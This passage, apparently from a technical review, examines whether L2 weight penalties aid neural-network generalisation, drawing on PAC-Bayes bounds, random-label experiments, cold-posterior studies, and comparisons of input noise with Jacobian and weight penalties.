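The first term is the Gaussian prior's contribution to the negative log posterior, so the formula combines the prior, the weight noise and the norm. The second term is zero when ρ = τ and positive otherwise. Unlike the Bayesian optimality result, the bound holds even if the prior is wrong, though a poor prior makes it looser.

Suppose a network has a million weights with ‖w‖² = 100, and n = 50,000. If ρ = τ = 0.1, KL is 5,000 and the square root is about 0.22. But noise of 0.1 is ten times the typical weight of 0.01, and would probably ruin the training loss. If the network tolerates only ρ = 0.01, no choice of τ brings the square root below 1.86, so the bound is vacuous. The bound therefore depends on how much weight noise the network can tolerate, as well as on the norm of its weights.

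Weight noise has a different effect from the input noise of the earlier derivations. In linear regression, it adds ρ²‖x‖² to the expected squared error of an example, which does not depend on w, whereas input noise adds s²‖w‖². The norm in the PAC-Bayes formula comes instead from the prior. In the two-layer example f(x) = w₁w₂x, however, weight noise adds ρ²(w₁² + w₂²)x² + ρ⁴x², which includes an L2 penalty, while input noise penalises only the slope, w₁w₂.

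### Sufficient but not explanatory

These bounds show that a small norm can be enough for good generalisation, provided it is small relative to the margin, the input lengths and √n. They do not by themselves establish that differences in norm explain why some trained models generalise better than others.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, illustrate the distinction with the support vector machine. This linear classifier uses the shortest w that gives every training example a score of at least one with the correct sign. Its test error has an upper bound proportional to ‖w‖. Multiplying w by ten after training leaves every classification unchanged, so the norm cannot be a direct cause of the error. Dziugaite and colleagues regard the norm as an effect of both the data and the algorithm. This argument does not apply to squared loss,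 because lengthening w changes the predictions and hence the error.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training limits a network's capacity enough to explain its test accuracy. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and left the training settings unchanged. A small Inception network with 1.6 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 10%, which is chance level. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs, so a class containing all these networks has near-maximal complexity and the resulting generalisation bound is vacuous.

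Most of these runs had no weight decay. When Zhang and colleagues added it, the Inception network and the fully connected networks still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, although AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, weight decay reduced training accuracy on random labels only from 95% to 88%. With the true labels, it changed CIFAR-10 test accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 percentage points, but on ImageNet without other regularisation it raised test accuracy from 60% to 67%.

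The experiment shows that a network trained with typical weight decay can still memorise its data. It does not rule out an explanation based on the norm that training reaches, because a fixed λ does not set a fixed limit on the norm, and random labels may require weight vectors with larger norms than true labels do. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the experiment with three kinds of network and finds that the learned weights also differ in rank, which is low in the inner layers with true labels and much higher with random ones.

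Zhang and colleagues also computed the smallest-norm solution with zero training error for a kernel method, which is a linear model on a very large set of fixed features, on handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images with wavelets increased the norm from 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. A smaller norm therefore need not mean a lower test error when the solutions use different features.

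### Bounds that grow with the dataset

Like test error, a useful bound should fall as the number of training examples, n, grows. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on handwritten digits with a five-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^−0.43, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the test error by about 63% and multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

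Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed overparameterised models, including a linear classifier, for which uniform convergence provably fails. Even if the class contains only the low-error functions that gradient descent finds, any two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous. They note that uniform convergence may still work if training includes weight decay, so their proof does not rule out useful bounds for models trained with an L2 penalty.

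### Ranking thousands of networks

Even a numerically vacuous bound could rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, comparing more than 40 complexity measures. Their main analysis used 2,187 combinations of seven training and architecture settings on CIFAR-10, and they trained over 10,000 networks in all. They stopped training at the same low training loss, so differences in the generalisation gap were essentially differences in test error.

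The table gives Kendall rank correlations between each measure and the gap. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the networks in the same order as their gaps, and −1 means the reverse order. The path norm combines the products of weights along every path from input to output, so it does not change when one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve. The PAC-Bayes measure mainly compares the norm with the largest random weight noise that keeps training error at or below 10%. The sharpness measure replaces random noise with the worst perturbation, scaled to the size of each weight.

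| Measure | All settings varied | Only weight decay varied |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.07 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Weight decay setting, in the order expected to help | – | 0.74 |

The last column is the most informative for the L2 penalty. The decay setting predicted the gap well, but the weight norm hardly did. If decay worked mainly by reducing the total norm, the norm should have predicted the gap about as well as the setting. Tolerance to weight perturbations did predict it about that well, although a correlation cannot establish that this tolerance caused the improvement. Dropout is also a problem for the norm explanation, because Jiang and colleagues found that more dropout usually reduced the gap while the norms grew.

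Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the worst cases because averages can hide failures. They evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs, with the runs in each pair differing in one setting. For at least one type of setting change, each measure always predicted the wrong direction. Most measures handled changes in dataset size well, and norm-based measures did better than others when the learning rate changed. The study did not vary weight decay.

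### The position in 2025 and 2026

Later work also weighs against the norm as a general explanation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and changed one training setting at a time. For small training sets, the path norm was about 100,000 with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, but near 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it to at least 100,000. Test error barely changed. This failure is more damaging because the path norm had been one of the better measures in the earlier comparison.

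The PAC-Bayes measure varied much less with the optimiser, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis also examined PAC-Bayes bounds for compressed networks, which are the tightest available. Their complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set, and much of the bound came from the training errors that compression introduced.

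A function-based bound, which uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, did better. It ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as data increased. This gives some support to explanations based on a prior, but the relevant prior is over functions, and the bound does not depend on the length of the trained weight vector. Zhang and Louis calculate the probability with a Gaussian-process approximation, which cannot reflect the optimiser or the features a network learns.

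*Mathematics of Data Science*, a 2026 textbook, still lists the generalisation of overparameterised networks among the central open questions, and says that Rademacher bounds for large networks are often vacuous. Some theorists now analyse the training process instead of classes of functions. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, study gradient descent with weight decay. They split test error into parts due to the data, incomplete optimisation and variation in the network's predictions between training points, and bound how the last part changes during training.

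Even in linear models, a small norm is not always necessary for good predictions. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a model with one useful input direction of variance γ, d useless directions of variance one and no label noise. It considers weight vectors that are linear combinations of the training inputs, as gradient descent from zero produces. For a range of sample sizes, every such vector with small test error has a larger norm than the ideal weight vector.

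Their formulas give an example with γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 50 training examples, in which always predicting zero has a test error of 1.

| Predictor | Squared norm | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest zero-error solution | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Best combination of training examples | 0.091 | 81 | 0.09 |
| Ideal weights | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The best available predictor has a squared norm 100 times that of the shortest solution, and it overshoots every training target by a factor of ten. It corresponds to λ = −990 in the ridge formula. The model is deliberately artificial, because its useless components are exactly orthogonal between examples. However, Ranade and Sahai report that the effect persists when the training inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

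## Experiments that test the Gaussian prior

The Bayesian explanation makes predictions that researchers can check without a generalisation bound. If the L2 penalty helps because a Gaussian prior is a sensible belief about the weights, researchers should be able to set λ using only the training data. Predictions averaged over the posterior should also be better than those of the single most probable network, and trained weights should look roughly Gaussian.

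### Setting λ from the evidence

Unlike cross-validation, the Bayesian way of choosing λ needs no held-out data. It maximises the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the training targets averaged over weights drawn from the prior:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | w) p(w) dw.

The evidence is low when the prior variance τ² is too small, because hardly any weight vectors from the prior fit the targets, and when τ² is too large, because most of the prior's probability goes to functions that fit badly. The log evidence is the sum of each target's log probability given the examples before it. High evidence therefore means predicting well after few examples as well as after many, which is related to low test error but not the same.

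For ridge regression, the integral has an exact solution. At the maximum,

τ² = ‖ŵ‖²/k and σ² = ‖y − Xŵ‖²/(n − k),

where k is the sum of the ridge shrinkage factors, which also appears in generalised cross-validation. It measures how many weights the data determine. David MacKay's 1992 paper *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* turned these conditions into a procedure. The user fits the model with a trial λ, computes τ² and σ² from the fit, sets λ = σ²/(nτ²), and repeats until λ stops changing.

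In the earlier case with 100 examples, 50 weights and uncorrelated inputs, the best λ was 0.5. At that value, k is 33.3 and the expected squared length of ŵ is 0.667, so the estimate of τ² is 0.02, which is correct. The evidence therefore gives the best λ without requiring the length of the true weights. The estimated λ varies somewhat between datasets. If σ² is known, it is about 0.64 when the squared length of the least-squares weights is one standard deviation below its mean, and 0.41 when it is one standard deviation above. Either value gives an expected error of about 0.34, compared with the minimum of 0.333.

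For neural networks, MacKay approximated the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the curvature of the loss in place of the dⱼ². He tested the method on small networks that learned to predict the position of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles. With one λ for all the weights, the evidence predicted test error poorly. He then used separate λs for the input weights, the hidden biases and the output weights, and networks with higher evidence tended to have lower test error.

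Changing the units of the targets rescales the output weights but not the input weights, so a single λ, which gives both layers the same prior variance, cannot suit both in every choice of units. MacKay's result supports the Bayesian explanation for small networks, provided the prior allows for differences between layers. It is also evidence against the plain sum of squares, the penalty most people use.

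Large networks are harder to test in this way. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a study of El Niño forecasting, McAfee and Barnes (2025) describe the evidence integral as computationally intractable for such networks. Most later experiments have instead sampled from the posterior.

### Sampling with noisy gradient descent

Adding the right amount of random noise to gradient descent makes it sample from a posterior instead of settling at one solution. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive this for squared loss with weight decay. Let f be the network's outputs on the training inputs, and let the weights change continuously according to

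dw = −∇V(w) dt + noise, with V(w) = ½(κ‖w‖² + ‖y − f‖²),

where κ is the rate of weight decay and the noise has variance v per unit of time in each weight. The gradient carries the weights downhill, while the noise spreads them out. If p(w) is the density of the weights, the first effect produces a flow of probability equal to −p∇V and the second a flow of −(v/2)∇p. The distribution stops changing when the two cancel everywhere, which happens when

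p(w) ∝ exp(−(κ‖w‖² + ‖y − f‖²)/v).

This is the posterior for a Gaussian prior with variance τ² = v/(2κ) and label noise with variance σ² = v/2. The corresponding penalty strength is σ²/(nτ²) = κ/n, which does not depend on the amount of noise. Physicists call this process Langevin dynamics.

If we multiply the noise level v that matches the true posterior by a number T, called the temperature, the sampler draws from the posterior density raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 0 there is no noise, and gradient descent ends at a MAP estimate or another local minimum of the penalised loss. Lowering T reduces σ² and τ² by the same factor, so λ and the most probable weights stay the same, but the samples gather more closely around the peaks.

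Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is also noisy, because it estimates the gradient from small batches of data. But the size of this noise differs between directions in weight space and is not set to match T = 1, so a conventionally trained network is not a draw from the posterior.

### Cold posteriors

If the prior and noise model are right, averaging predictions over the posterior at temperature T = 1 should give the best results on average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that lower temperatures did better, and called this the cold-posterior effect.

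They sampled the weights of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, with a prior variance of 1. On CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions at temperature T = 1 were 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for one network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better accuracy and cross-entropy than T = 1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged predictions beat both those at T = 1 and those of the single network. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

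The comparison with the single image classifier somewhat disadvantages the posterior, because the classifier had a much stronger L2 penalty. With cross-entropy loss, a prior variance of τ² corresponds to λ = 1/(2nτ²), or 0.00001 for 50,000 images and τ² = 1. Wenzel and colleagues trained the classifier with an L2 coefficient of 0.002, which is at least 100 times as strong. The comparison between temperatures does not have this problem, because λ is the same at every temperature.

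They checked whether inaccurate sampling had produced the effect. They generated artificial data from small networks whose weights were drawn from the prior, so T = 1 had to be best on average. With their sampler, T = 1 was best, and the results closely matched those of a more exact method. They also estimated performance on the real data with infinitely many samples, and T = 1 was still worse than lower temperatures.

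Wenzel and colleagues then examined the prior. A typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, so the prior poorly described anyone's beliefs about image classifiers. Changing the prior variance did not help, because the best temperature was still well below one for every variance they tried. A variance of 0.001 gave poor results at all temperatures. In simpler fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as the networks became wider or deeper. They concluded that the prior was probably part of the problem but might not be the only cause.

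### Augmented images and curated labels

Their image experiments used data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image. Two orientations and 81 shifts gave 162 versions of every image. The training loss averages over these versions, so each image still counts as one example in the posterior. But the versions also provide the information that flips and shifts leave the label unchanged, so an augmented image should arguably count as more than one. Lowering the temperature T has a similar effect because it multiplies the weight of the data by 1/T, although it also narrows the prior.

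Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reran the original code and found that the cold-posterior effect disappeared without data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had already removed both augmentation and batch normalisation. Accuracy was then 87.8% at a temperature of about 0.02 and 87.1% at T = 1, with almost identical cross-entropy. The gap narrowed mostly because the cold posterior's accuracy fell from above 92.2%, while accuracy at T = 1 fell by only 1.1 percentage points. Augmentation therefore helps cold posteriors much more than it helps the posterior at T = 1.

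This cannot explain the result for film reviews, where there was no augmentation. Another possibility is that the likelihood is wrong. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argues that the usual likelihood ignores how people build image datasets. Curators tend to discard ambiguous images, so the remaining labels are more reliable than that likelihood implies.

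Suppose S people label each image independently, and the curators keep an image only if all of them agree. If each person chooses a given class with probability p, they all choose it with probability p^S. The log-likelihood of that label is then S times as large as usual. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature of the data term to 1/S while leaving the prior unchanged, so the appropriate λ falls by a factor of S. On this account, a cold posterior can work well even if the Gaussian prior is reasonable, because the standard model overestimates the label noise.

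### Longer sampling runs

Izmailov and colleagues also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior far more thoroughly than earlier work had. This method treats the weight vector as the position of a particle sliding without friction over a landscape whose height is the penalised loss. It gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Each step uses the gradient on the full dataset, which avoids batch noise.

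For CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps, and the researchers kept 720 samples from three runs. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data. They used 40,960 of the training images without augmentation, and replaced batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately. The table gives their results on the normal test images and on versions with noise, blur and other corruptions.

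| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average at T = 1 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Average of 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

On normal images, the posterior average beat the single network by 6.2 percentage points, as the Bayesian explanation predicts. But McAfee and Barnes point out that, for convex losses such as cross-entropy, the loss of an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average loss of the individual networks, whatever prior they came from. The average of the 50 separately trained networks is therefore a better comparison. It beat the single network by about five points, so sampling the posterior added roughly one point.

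Izmailov and colleagues tried six temperatures on film reviews, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. This contradicts the earlier result, but they used a prior variance of about 0.02 instead of 1, as well as a different sampling method. Together, the two studies suggest that cold posteriors result from particular choices in the model and data, and are not inevitable with a Gaussian prior.

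Izmailov and colleagues then changed the shape of the prior. On film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians, and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails. Each figure comes from a single run of 80 samples, so the differences are too small to rank the priors. The variance of the Gaussian prior made little difference over a wide range, although very small values hurt performance. The researchers concluded that the network's architecture influences which functions are likely more than the prior on the weights does. These results suggest that the Gaussian prior is not a bad one, but they also make it hard to attribute good predictions to its particular shape.

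The best prior variance also depended on the method. For film reviews, tuning selected a variance of 1/40 for sampling, but a weight decay equivalent to a variance of 1/3 for training one network. For CIFAR-10, the values were 1/5 and 1/10 respectively. The best λ for a single network therefore does not reliably indicate the best prior variance for sampling the posterior, which can be smaller or larger than the variance λ implies.

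### The weights of trained networks

In *Bayesian neural network priors revisited* (2022), Fortuin and colleagues examined the weights of image classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent. Weights in fully connected networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning that very large values were more common. In convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, neighbouring weights in a filter were strongly correlated. Priors with these properties improved predictions on several datasets. They reduced the cold-posterior effect in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in ResNets.

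Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found heavy-tailed weights in Q-networks, which estimate the future reward from each action an agent could take. They pooled hidden-layer weights from agents trained in 18 simple environments. A Laplace distribution fitted the weights much better than a Gaussian. Their Bayesian agents also showed a cold-posterior effect in simplified Atari games, although they were trained without data augmentation. Agents with colder posteriors scored higher even in the game the researchers had used to tune the settings at T = 1.

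Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same variance improved the T = 1 agents without further tuning. A prior fitted to weights from other environments improved them further, and nearly closed the gap with T = 0 in three of the games. Neither change had much effect at T = 0. An L2-penalised network is the T = 0 case with a Gaussian prior, so its performance apparently depended little on whether the prior had the right shape. The agents used posterior samples to decide which actions to explore, so their scores reflect exploration as well as prediction.

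The Gaussian likelihood was also wrong, because the agents' prediction errors did not follow a Gaussian distribution in any of the 19 environments that van der Vaart and colleagues tested. When they replaced it with a distribution fitted to the actual errors and kept the fitted prior, the cold-posterior effect disappeared, and T = 1 beat T = 0 in every game except one, where the agents learned nothing. But all of these agents scored well below those that combined the fitted prior with a Gaussian likelihood.

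A pooled set of weights can have heavy tails even if each weight has a Gaussian prior. Suppose half the weights come from a Gaussian with variance 0.1 and the other half from one with variance 1.9. The overall variance is 1 and the average fourth power is 5.4, compared with 3 for a single Gaussian and 6 for a Laplace distribution of the same variance. Different variances in different layers or tasks could therefore produce much of the observed shape, and the remedy would be a separate λ for each group, as in MacKay's experiment.

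In *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025) analyse a prior of this kind, in which all the weights leaving a hidden unit share a random variance. This makes the weights dependent and, for some distributions of that variance, heavy-tailed. They say that independent Gaussian weights are often unrealistic, citing earlier measurements.

Trained weights are also hard to use as evidence about the prior because, even if the prior is exactly right, penalised weights are smaller on average than the true ones. In the example with 50 weights, their expected mean square is 0.013 instead of 0.02. Draws from the posterior have the correct 0.02 because they vary around the ridge estimate with a variance of 0.007. In large networks, however, posterior draws match the prior for another reason, so they may not be a better test of it than trained weights.

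### Why posterior weights resemble the prior

Kobialka and colleagues use the term "prior conformity" for the tendency of individual weights in large networks to keep their prior distribution. Linear regression shows how it arises. The posterior variance along direction vⱼ is

σ² / (dⱼ² + nλ).

If the training inputs do not vary along that direction, dⱼ is zero and the variance is σ²/(nλ), which equals τ², so the data have not changed the prior there. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, this is true of at least 900 directions. Even if the examples determined the other 100 perfectly, the weights would keep 90% of their prior variance on average.

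The same argument applies approximately near a well-fitting neural network, with the parameter Jacobian in place of X. Redundant hidden units create many directions in which the weights can move without changing the outputs on the training data. The loss is flat in these directions, so only the prior limits how far the weights spread. In the long runs of Izmailov and colleagues, most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's, which fits this account.

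Kobialka and colleagues compared a small and a large network on a regression task about concrete. The two predicted about equally well, but the small network's weights had irregular distributions that differed between sampling runs, while the large network's weight distributions looked much more like the prior. Agreement with the prior therefore reflected the number of redundant weights rather than the quality of the predictions. Even in larger networks, the weight distributions in the first and last layers often kept distinctive shapes.

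The relationships between weights can still contain what the network has learned. In the earlier linear network with M hidden units, a posterior concentrated on the slope β gives the two weights of each unit a covariance of β/M. With M = 100, β = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the correlation within each pair is about 0.1, and each weight on its own looks like a draw from the prior. The 100 covariances add up to the entire slope. Kobialka and colleagues likewise found complex correlations between weights in larger networks whose individual weight distributions looked like the prior.

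A match between sampled weights and a Gaussian prior is thus weak evidence that the prior is good. If the user had doubled the prior variance, the redundant weights would have spread out to match it. A better test is to change the prior and see whether this improves the predictions or the marginal likelihood.

Prior conformity can also make the posterior predict worse than the MAP estimate. Suppose a pixel is black in every training image, so its input is always zero. The L2 penalty sets the weights on that pixel to zero, but posterior samples give them random values with variance τ². These random weights have no effect while the pixel is black, but if a test image has noise there, they pass the noise on to the rest of the network.

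This may partly explain why the posterior average did so poorly on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues saw a similar failure when they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to test images of handwritten digits. A network trained by stochastic gradient descent was still nearly 60% accurate, while a single posterior sample was only about 20% accurate. The L2 penalty helps on such inputs by removing unused weights, which a faithful sample from the Gaussian posterior does not do.

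## Experiments comparing input noise with weight penalties

If the L2 penalty helps because it imitates input noise, a network should predict about equally well when trained with noisy inputs, a penalty on its input Jacobian or an L2 penalty. Each method should also help when the test inputs are perturbed. In experiments, noise and the Jacobian penalty often give similar results, but the L2 penalty usually does worse than either.

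### Early experiments

People trained networks on noisy inputs before anyone had a theory of why it worked. *Noise-injected neural networks show promise for use on small-sample expression data* (2006) credits Sietsma and Dow (1991) with finding that such networks can misclassify fewer examples.

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*, calculated part of the effect for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Their hidden units use the cumulative Gaussian distribution, which closely resembles the usual sigmoid. Averaging a unit's output over Gaussian input noise of variance s² is then the same as dividing its threshold and its incoming weight vector w by

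√(1 + s²‖w‖²).

With s = 0.1, a weight vector of length 1 shrinks to 0.995, one of length 10 shrinks to 7.1, and no vector is longer than 10 after shrinking. Reed and colleagues checked the formula on a network with two inputs and three hidden units. Averaging over 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a 64 × 64 grid took about 20 hours on a personal computer, while rescaling the weights took a few seconds. The root-mean-square difference between the averaged output and the rescaled network's output was 0.0145.

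They noted that the rescaling resembles weight decay, but it is more like a limit on the norm of each hidden unit's weight vector, because it hardly changes short vectors. It also gives only the average output of a trained network. Training on noisy inputs additionally penalises the variation of the output around that average, which produces the squared slopes in Bishop's penalty.

An compared the effects of adding noise to different parts of the network. Weak noise on the outputs only adds a constant to the training objective, so it cannot improve generalisation. *Quantum machine learning*, a 2018 review, reports that An found improvements from input noise, and sometimes from weight noise, in some settings. Krogh and Hertz found the opposite for weight noise, but in a linear network, where such noise does not act as an L2 penalty.

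*Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) compared penalties with noise and with early stopping, which ends training before the network fully fits the training data. Suppose the loss is quadratic and gradient descent starts from zero with learning rate η. After t steps, the weight along a direction with curvature h is its least-squares value times 1 − (1 − ηh)^t. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the factor is h/(h + 2λ). The two factors are similar when λ is about 1/(2ηt), so stopping after 1,000 steps with η = 0.01 resembles a penalty with λ = 0.05.

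Bishop also trained networks on measurements of oil flow in pipelines, using either ten noisy copies of each example or the slope penalty on clean data. He plotted training error against the strength of the noise or penalty. This can show whether the two methods fit the training data similarly, but not which predicts better on new data. He recommended penalties for most applications, partly because they require less computation than processing many noisy copies. Separate penalties for different groups of weights are also hard to reproduce with noise.

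Later comparisons on small networks were more favourable to noise. *Noise injection for training artificial neural networks* (Zur, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) compared noise injection with weight decay and early stopping as a remedy for overfitting. In a related study, Yulei Jiang and colleagues found that noise was at least as effective as the other two in simulations and in computer-aided medical diagnosis.

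### Handwritten digits

Rifai and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the three methods. They trained networks with tanh hidden units on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They also used a version of MNIST with every pixel set to black or white, and a smaller dataset, USPS, with 7,291 training and 2,007 test images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives test errors.

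| Training method | MNIST | Black-and-white MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or noise | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| L2 penalty | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.60% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.70% | 4.85% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and Jacobian penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.60% |

The error counts for noise and the Jacobian penalty differed by only two test images on MNIST, five on the black-and-white version and none on USPS. Networks trained with the L2 penalty made 33, 50 and 15 more errors than those trained with noise. The USPS gap could be due to chance, as could the 19 extra errors that the L2 penalty appeared to cause on black-and-white digits compared with no penalty. But the results overall support Bishop's theorem, which links input noise to a penalty on the network's slopes, and count against the idea that an L2 penalty on the weights has the same effect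 as noise.

One possible reason for the difference is that large weights can make a network less sensitive to its inputs by saturating its units, pushing their outputs close to the upper or lower limit. An L2 penalty discourages this. Rifai and colleagues found that hidden units in their Jacobian-penalised network were more often saturated or in the nearly linear middle of their range.

Networks with ReLU units benefited less from noise than from the Jacobian penalty alone. Combining the two methods brought a gain, which suggests that neither fully replaces the other. Rifai and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra penalty on second derivatives.

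### Stronger noise and noise in hidden layers

Dhifallah and Lu's random-feature model, which also covers stronger noise, has the form f(x) = wᵀφ(Fᵀx), where F is a fixed random matrix and φ is the activation function. With many noisy copies of each example, the noise adds a penalty of the form

a‖Fw‖² + b‖w‖².

If φ is linear, a is the noise variance and b is zero, so the penalty is the noise variance times the squared slope, as in linear regression. If φ instead outputs only +1 or −1 and the noise is as large as the inputs, the formulas give a ≈ 0.32 and b ≈ 0.35. The noise also replaces φ with a different effective activation function, which no penalty on w can do.

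With ℓ noisy copies of each example, the model has ℓn examples to fit, so test error peaks at ℓ weights per original example instead of one. The copies lower the test error of models with fewer weights than this. In the simulations, 70 to 180 copies were enough to come close to the limit of infinitely many. Dropout generally needed fewer copies and performed about as well in that limit.

The best noise level can be surprisingly high. Dhifallah and Lu compared models of different sizes on a classification problem without label noise. With input noise at half the standard deviation of the inputs, test error fell and then rose as the model grew. With noise at four times the standard deviation of the inputs, test error kept falling. Bishop's formula assumes small noise, so it cannot explain this benefit.

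With weaker noise, an explicit penalty can reproduce the effect even in deep networks. Camuto and colleagues trained convolutional and four-layer fully connected networks to recognise photographed house numbers. They either added noise of variance 0.1 to the input and every hidden layer, or used their Jacobian-based penalty without noise. The test loss followed a similar course under both methods throughout training, and the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights did too in a smaller network. This is stronger evidence for the formula than their earlier checks, which covered only the start of training.

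Noise in hidden layers also affects later layers more, because a later layer receives the noise from every layer before it and its slopes therefore appear more often in the penalty. In six-layer ReLU networks trained with noise, Camuto and colleagues found that the squared size of the active weights fell from one layer to the next. Networks trained without noise did not show this pattern. An L2 penalty with a single λ applies the same strength to every layer, so it does not directly favour smaller weights in later layers.

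### Forecasting a chaotic system

Small errors are more damaging when a model's predictions become its next inputs. Wikner, Harvey and colleagues studied this in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) with reservoir computing, which uses a recurrent network with fixed random connections. Training fits only the output weights, by least squares, so adding an L2 penalty gives ordinary ridge regression on the network's internal state.

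The experiments used networks of 500 units to forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in space and time. Each network learned to predict one step ahead from 20,000 steps of training data, then made longer forecasts by using its own predictions as input. A forecast was stable if it kept approximately following the equation over a long run. Its valid time was how long its error stayed within 20% of the typical distance between two states of the system, measured in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is the time a small error in the true system takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

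The table gives results at the best strengths Wikner and colleagues found. Linearised noise is a penalty they derived from the effect of many small noise samples.

| Training method | Stable forecasts out of 1,000 | Median valid time |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or noise | 0 | 0.05 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0 | 0.25 |
| L2 penalty | 565 | 0.71 |
| Jacobian and L2 penalties | 1,000 | 2.88 |
| Input noise and L2 penalty | 1,000 | 4.24 |
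| Linearised noise and L2 penalty | 1,000 | 4.27 |

The L2 penalty did better than the Jacobian penalty when used alone, the reverse of the result for digits. Combining the two made every forecast stable, and combining noise with an L2 penalty gave even longer valid times. The best λ was 10⁻⁶ for the L2 penalty alone but about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ with noise, so the network needed hardly any shrinkage once noise had made it less sensitive to its inputs.

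Noise outperformed the Jacobian penalty even though the noise's standard deviation was only about 0.0002 times that of the inputs, so large noise cannot explain the difference. Because the network has memory, noise added at one step continues to affect the internal state at later steps, whereas the Jacobian penalty covers only the most recent input. The linearised-noise penalty extends the Jacobian penalty to include the slopes with respect to the three preceding inputs, and it matched real noise almost exactly. A penalty can therefore replace small noise in a recurrent network if it covers enough past inputs.

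The penalties were easier to tune than the noise. To change the noise level, Wikner and colleagues had to run the whole training series through the network again. To change the strength of a penalty, they only had to rescale a matrix they had already computed and solve for the output weights. This was useful because the longest valid times occurred close to the point where some forecasts became unstable. But in a network where training adjusts every layer, changing either the penalty strength or the noise level requires another training run.

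Noise can shrink the weights as well. In a 2017 study of similar networks, *The combination of circle topology and leaky integrator neurons remarkably improves the performance of echo state network on time series prediction*, adding more noise during training led to smaller output weights. A fall in the weight norm therefore does not show whether the benefit comes from smaller weights or from lower sensitivity to the inputs. According to the study, noise can also make forecasts more stable but less accurate.

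### Perturbed test inputs

The input-noise explanation predicts the largest benefit when test inputs are perturbed in the same way as the training inputs. Rifai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to test inputs and found that networks trained with the Jacobian penalty were more robust, particularly those also trained with input noise.

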